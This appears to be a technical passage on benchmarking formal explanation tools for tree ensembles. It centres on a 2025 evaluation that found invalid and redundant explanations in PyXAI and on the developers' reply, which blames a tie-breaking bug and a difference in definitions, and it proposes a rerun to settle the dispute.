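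A benchmark report should also give the sizes before and after removal, not just a percentage. Marques-Silva's 2023 paper lists the share of redundant features for each path in a small decision tree. One path shrinks from four features to three, and another from four to two. The correct shares are 25% and 50%, but the paper gives 40% and 60%, apparently from counting five features on each path, the number in the whole tree, instead of four. The mistake is easy to find because the paper also lists the features.

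An evaluator cannot always count surplus features in an invalid explanation. Another example in the same paper is a decision list, in which the first rule that applies determines the class. Its first four rules are:

1. If x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1, the class is 1.
2. If x₂ = 1, x₄ = 1 and x₆ = 1, the class is 0.
3. If x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the class is 1.
4. If x₄ = 1 and x₆ = 1, the class is 0.

For the instance (0,1,0,1,0,1), rule 2 applies, which suggests the explanation {2,4,6}, but this set is invalid because rule 1 could apply first. Adding feature 3 makes it valid but redundant, since {3,4,6} is enough. Adding feature 1 instead gives {1,2,4,6}, which is an AXp. Feature 2 is therefore redundant if we add feature 3 but needed if we add feature 1, although Marques-Silva calls it irrelevant.

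Izza and colleagues observed that Anchor's explanations often include features outside a decision tree's path. An AXp can also include such features, as {3,4} does in the four-feature example, so counting them can't replace checking whether explanations are invalid or redundant.

Abductive and contrastive explanations need separate rows because the same solver error can make one kind invalid and the other redundant. Combined figures would hide this pattern, which can help identify the cause.

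On average, 14% or 73% of Anchor's explanations for boosted trees were valid, depending on which inputs Yu and colleagues allowed. Readers cannot interpret either figure or compare it with another study without knowing which inputs were allowed.

The report should include a counterexample for each invalid explanation and state whether the counterexample comes from the data or at least satisfies the domain theory. For each redundant explanation, it should give a smaller valid set, with the solver's proof if there is one, so that others can check that set directly. The report should also give the precision of invalid explanations where possible, because an explanation that fails for 1% of inputs is less misleading than one that fails for a third of them.

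### Redundancy in later studies

Yu and colleagues tested explanations for both validity and redundancy in 2022 but tabulated only validity. They took the valid explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, removed unneeded features and plotted the sizes before and after. The vast majority were not minimal, and the difference in size grew when they applied the rules learned from the data. They did not give redundancy rates for each tool, so readers cannot compare these results directly with the 2020 results.

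*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (March 2026) compares two formal methods with Anchor on computing time and explanation length. It does not test whether the formal explanations are valid, because the algorithms guarantee that they are, but an implementation with bugs can still produce invalid ones. Length is also hard to interpret without knowing validity, since Anchor's explanations in the 2019 study were short largely because they left out features needed to guarantee the prediction.

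The 2025 evaluation of PyXAI comes closer to a full report. It tests a formal tool's actual output, gives separate rates for invalid and redundant explanations, and puts abductive and contrastive explanations in separate tables.

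## The 2025 evaluation of PyXAI and its makers' reply

Audemard and colleagues at the University of Artois in France developed PyXAI, a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees by analysing the model itself instead of sampling its behaviour. On PyXAI's home page, the developers contrast this approach with LIME and SHAP, which they say offer no guarantees of rigour, and cite critical studies by Marques-Silva, Huang and Ignatiev.

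In November 2025 those three researchers and Yacine Izza published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, which proposes a method for validating formal explainers and applies it to PyXAI. They found incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they analysed.

The evaluators used the feature-based definitions and kept two kinds of failure apart:

| Failure | Abductive explanation | Contrastive explanation |
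|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Not a weak abductive explanation (WAXp) | Not a weak contrastive explanation (WCXp) |
| Redundant | A WAXp but not an AXp | A WCXp but not a CXp |

In their reply, PyXAI's developers accept that the invalid abductive explanations were real errors and blame a bug. They attribute the many redundant explanations to the evaluators' choice of definition.

### The tie-breaking bug

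In PyXAI, class 0 wins a tied vote between two classes. The developers found that their code did not apply this rule properly and fixed the error in version 1.1.1.

The developers do not describe the faulty code, but slides from April 2026 by Audemard and colleagues show how such an error can arise. To check an explanation of a class 1 prediction, the solver in the slides looks for an input on which more than half of the trees vote for class 0. This works when the number of trees is odd, but in a forest of four trees it requires three votes for class 0, even though two are enough because class 0 wins ties. If an explanation guarantees only two votes for class 1, the solver can miss a counterexample with a 2–2 vote and accept an invalid explanation.

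The same formula is correct for class 0 predictions, because class 1 needs more than half of the votes to win. If the old code used this formula, the bug would have affected only explanations of class 1 predictions. Anyone with the evaluators' results could check whether all the invalid explanations are for class 1 predictions.

The developers write that these cases do not look frequent and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees. This is plausible, but they do not test it. In the version of the bug described above, an explanation is wrong only if the lowest number of votes it guarantees is exactly half, which should be less likely in a larger forest because there are more possible totals. However, explainers remove conditions until the guaranteed vote is about as low as the solver allows, which makes totals near one half more likely. A simpler test would be to use an odd number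 of trees, because two classes cannot then tie and any remaining invalid explanations must have another cause.

The dispute over definitions cannot account for an invalid abductive explanation of numerical features, because a valid explanation stays valid when its conditions are converted into features. With categorical features, however, an evaluator could find counterexamples that PyXAI rules out when its domain theory is on. For example, if a dataset records colour in separate yes-or-no columns for red, green and blue, an evaluator who treats the columns as independent features could find a counterexample that is both red and green.

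### The developers' example

PyXAI's developers say their explanations are minimal over conditions under a domain theory, not over features. They show why this matters with a forest that has a numerical feature A and a Boolean feature B. The prediction is positive when A is above 5 and either A is at most 30 or B is false. The instance has A = 25 and B false, so the prediction is positive.

{A} is the only AXp over features. Fixing A at 25 guarantees a positive prediction whatever B is, but fixing B alone does not, because A could be 3. There are two minimal explanations over conditions.

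| Explanation | Inputs it covers | Over features | Over conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 25 | A = 25, with B true or false | {A}, an AXp | Not built from the trees' conditions |
| A above 5 and not above 30 | A from just above 5 to 30, with B true or false | {A}, an AXp | Minimal |
| A above 5 and B false | Any A above 5, with B false | {A,B}, redundant | Minimal |

Both conditions in the last explanation are necessary. If "A above 5" is dropped, the input with A = 3 and B false is a counterexample. If "B false" is dropped, the input with A = 35 and B true is a counterexample. Yet the evaluators' test counts this explanation as redundant, because the exact value of A alone would be enough.

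Both condition-based explanations are correct by PyXAI's definition, but only one passes the evaluators' test. A deletion-based tool returns the explanation that uses only A if it tries to remove "B false" first, and the one that uses A and B if it tries to remove "A not above 30" first. A redundancy rate measured over features can therefore depend partly on which correct explanation the solver finds.

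The domain theory makes no difference in this example, because it rules out only inputs where A is above 30 but not above 5, and neither counterexample is such an input. The example therefore supports the developers' point about conditions, but gives no evidence about how many failures come from the theory.

### Is the condition-based explanation better?

The developers argue that more general explanations help people find mistakes in a model. Suppose the forest decides whether a patient can receive a medication, A is the patient's age, and B records whether the patient has had a particular vaccine. A doctor may see nothing wrong with the explanation "age = 25". But "age > 5" shows that the model would also approve the medication for a six-year-old, which is a mistake if children should not take it.

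This is a good reason to show ranges of values, but a tool can show a range without adding B. Izza and colleagues' inflated explanations would start from {A} and widen the age to "above 5 and not above 30". The doctor would see the same problem, and the explanation would contain only a feature that the AXp needs.

The explanation with B does have the advantage of covering unvaccinated patients over 30, which no explanation using A alone can do. If ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of the patients at each age are vaccinated, "above 5 and not above 30" covers 25% of patients, while "above 5 and not vaccinated" covers 47.5%. In 2025, Izza and colleagues proposed a score for finding the most general explanation. Measured by share of the feature space, it would favour the second explanation. So an explanation that three of the evaluators would prefer under one of their own criteria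 can count as redundant under another.

Marques-Silva, another of the evaluators, also accepts explanations that use comparisons other than "equals". In his 2026 talk he describes them as a generalisation of the standard definition and credits the idea to work from 2021. The two sides agree that both kinds of explanation are legitimate but disagree about which definition PyXAI should have to satisfy.

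### Contrastive explanations

In the developers' example, {A} is also the only contrastive explanation over features. Lowering A to 3 makes the prediction negative, while changing B alone leaves it positive. The developers object that the user cannot tell from {A} how to change A, since A = 26 would still give a positive prediction.

There are two contrastive explanations when expressed as conditions. One lowers A to 5 or below, and the other raises A above 30 and makes B true. The developers prefer the second because a patient can grow older and get vaccinated but cannot become younger. Expressed as features, the second explanation is {A,B}, which the evaluators would call redundant.

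However, PyXAI would probably not return that explanation. *Contrastive Reasons*, PyXAI's documentation page for random forests, states that the library can compute only the contrastive explanations with the fewest conditions. Bringing A down to 5 changes one condition, while the alternative changes two. The function would therefore return the first, which converts to {A} and passes the evaluators' test.

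Alice, the loan applicant in PyXAI's documentation, is a better example. With the domain theory on, her two options are to earn at least 30, or to earn at least 20 and have repaid her earlier loan. Each option changes two conditions, so PyXAI returns both. As sets of features, these options are {income} and {income, earlier loan}. The second set is redundant because a large enough rise in income is sufficient by itself. PyXAI therefore fails the evaluators' test here even though it works as its developers intended.

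A disagreement over minimality cannot account for an invalid contrastive explanation. In both of the evaluators' published examples, PyXAI returned only feature 1. A single feature cannot be redundant, so these answers could be wrong only if no change to feature 1 altered the class. PyXAI's developers attribute the results to the missing domain theory. With the theory enabled, PyXAI returns a condition on feature 7 for the random forest.

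### The theory was optional

The developers write that PyXAI should take the theory into account, but users have to turn it on. The real-data example in the current random-forest tutorial on contrastive explanations doesn't turn it on, while the boosted-tree tutorial, also titled *Contrastive Reasons*, advises that "it is better to activate the theory". Someone who copied the random-forest example would therefore run PyXAI without the theory, which its developers now say leads to incorrect explanations.

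The printed explanation may not reveal the problem, because PyXAI removes implied conditions before printing. Alice's impossible answer with the theory off changes only "income below 30", while one of her answers with the theory on changes both income conditions, but both are printed as "income below 30". An evaluator needs the original list of conditions to tell them apart.

Version 2.0 of PyXAI has a safer design for one kind of explanation. According to its random-forest documentation, *Class ExplainerRF (extends Explainer)*, the functions for coverage reasons stop with an error if there is no domain theory. The entries for sufficient and contrastive reasons list no such check.

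### Which definition PyXAI's documentation gives

The reply ends with the argument that nobody can judge an algorithm's correctness against the wrong specification. That is true, but PyXAI's documentation does not give one consistent specification.

| Explanation | How the developers define it | Definition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason, random forest | A "term of the binary representation", restated as a subset of the instance's "characteristics" | Conditions, though the restatement is ambiguous |
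| Sufficient reason, boosted tree | A subset of the instance's "characteristics", such as A₁ = 4 and A₄ = 1 | Features |
| Contrastive reason, both models | A subset of the terms describing the instance, restated as a subset of its "characteristics" | Ambiguous |
| Sufficient reason, version 2.0 function for random forests | A "(typically) minimal subset of the binary representation" | Conditions |

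PyXAI's *Concepts* page makes clear that a "binary representation" is a list of yes-or-no variables, one for each condition in the model. In its example, a decision tree for the iris data has eight such variables, although the dataset has four features. A reader who looks up the term would understand the random-forest definition as the developers do.

On the same random-forest page, however, PyXAI's developers restate the definition, describing a sufficient reason as a minimal subset of the instance's characteristics such that any instance sharing them gets the same class. If a person's age is 25, a reader could reasonably take the characteristic to be "age = 25", which leads to the evaluators' definition. The example that follows does not resolve the ambiguity, because all its features are yes-or-no and each corresponds to one condition.

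The documentation's boosted-tree page supports the evaluators more clearly. Its example of a sufficient reason, "A₁ = 4, A₄ = 1", gives exact feature values. The trees in that model test only whether A₁ is above 2, so the prediction is just as certain when A₁ is 3. An explanation based on conditions would cover that case, but this one does not.

This definition hardly affects the abductive results, however, because the developers say the algorithms for computing sufficient reasons of boosted trees are still under development. PyXAI offers tree-specific reasons instead, which are not guaranteed to be subset-minimal. The ambiguity is not new, since an older copy of PyXAI's documentation already uses the word "characteristics" in describing contrastive explanations of boosted trees, which PyXAI can compute.

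The clearest statement in the developers' favour is in the version 2.0 function reference, which they wrote after the evaluation. Even there, the word "typically" weakens the promise of minimality, and the developers also call sufficient reasons "AXps", the evaluators' term for explanations that are minimal over features.

The developers therefore have the better case for random forests, since their main definition is about conditions. But the evaluators' reading fits PyXAI's second definition on the random-forest page and its only example on the boosted-tree page.

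### What the reply leaves unexplained

The reply shows that a difference in definition can produce redundant explanations, though it does not show how many of the reported failures arose this way. The developers write that using the right definitions "changes the picture a lot", but they do not repeat the evaluation or give a corrected rate. Their code update includes scripts for three of the evaluators' examples, one on the tie-breaking bug and two on contrastive explanations. None of these scripts tests the claim about redundant abductive explanations.

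Some explanations may be redundant even by PyXAI's own definition. When a search for a contrastive explanation runs out of time, PyXAI can return an approximation that contains unneeded conditions. In the PyXAI tutorial, a random forest distinguishes handwritten fours from nines using 29,013 conditions. With a ten-second limit, PyXAI returns an explanation involving 57 pixels, which the tutorial's code labels an approximation. If the evaluation included results like this, they would not be minimal even if minimality were judged by conditions instead of features.

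The developers later found other errors. PyXAI's *Release Notes* report that version 2.0.0 fixes wrong predictions and explanations that occurred with XGBoost versions newer than 1.7.3. XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees, adds a starting value, the base score, to the total from the trees, and the newer versions store it differently. For a two-class model, a base score of p has to be converted to ln(p/(1 − p)) before it is added.

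A mistake in converting the base score can change the predicted class. If the base score is 0.4, the converted value is about −0.41. If the trees add up to 0.3, the correct total is about −0.11, which gives class 0. A tool that added 0.4 without converting it would get 0.7 and class 1. Its explanations could then be invalid for the real model, even if its solver worked correctly. The release notes do not link this bug to the 2025 evaluation, and it would have affected the results only if the evaluators used one of the newer XGBoost versions.

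According to its release notes, version 1.1.1 addresses the bugs documented in the evaluators' paper. The notes also link to the reply. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva cites the evaluation to show that publicly available formal explainers can have bugs. The tie-breaking error alone supports that statement. He does not discuss the objection about definitions, and neither the release notes nor the talk includes a recount.

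### A rerun that would settle it

A fair rerun would use the same trained models and instances as the original evaluation and test every explanation under both definitions. It would run both the version of PyXAI the evaluators used and the corrected one, each with the domain theory on and off, to separate the effect of the bug fixes from that of the theory.

For each explanation, the evaluator would:

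1. Save the original conditions, before PyXAI simplifies them for display, and record whether the search ran out of time.
2. Use an exact solver to test whether the conditions are valid and minimal, allowing only inputs that obey the domain theory.
3. Convert the conditions to features and test the result again.

Both tests can use the same encoding of the model. The solver fixes only the conditions in the explanation when it tests conditions, but fixes every condition that involves a chosen feature when it tests features. In the developers' example, fixing A at 25 means fixing both "A above 5" and "A not above 30", so the feature-based test finds B unnecessary.

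The encodings that Izza and colleagues published in March 2026 cover both random forests and boosted trees, so they could provide the solver's description of the model. But four of the five researchers who wrote that paper also carried out the PyXAI evaluation. Both sides would find the result more convincing if a separately written encoding also produced it.

The evaluator would also have to make sure that all the explanations are for the same forest. PyXAI counts each tree's vote equally, while Izza and colleagues describe the forests in scikit-learn, a common machine-learning library, as using weighted votes. The two rules can choose different classes for the same input. An evaluator who checked PyXAI's explanations against scikit-learn's predictions could therefore find apparent counterexamples caused only by the difference in voting rules.

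For an abductive explanation, the two tests can give these results:

| Over features | Over conditions | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Invalid | PyXAI has made an error, or the model or voting rule does not match |
| Redundant | Minimal | The definitions differ, as the developers say |
| Redundant | Redundant | The explanation fails both definitions |
| Minimal | Redundant | The explanation has an unneeded condition that the feature-based test cannot detect |
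| Minimal | Minimal | The explanation passes both tests |

The second and third rows would decide the main dispute. If nearly all the explanations with redundant features are still minimal as sets of conditions, the developers' reply is right about the abductive failures. If many are redundant under both definitions, even with the theory enabled and no time-outs, PyXAI does not meet its own specification.

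The recount using the developers' definition could also reveal failures that a test over features cannot detect, such as the two implied conditions in PyXAI's sufficient reason for the reoffending data. PyXAI's redundancy rate could therefore fall on some datasets and rise on others.
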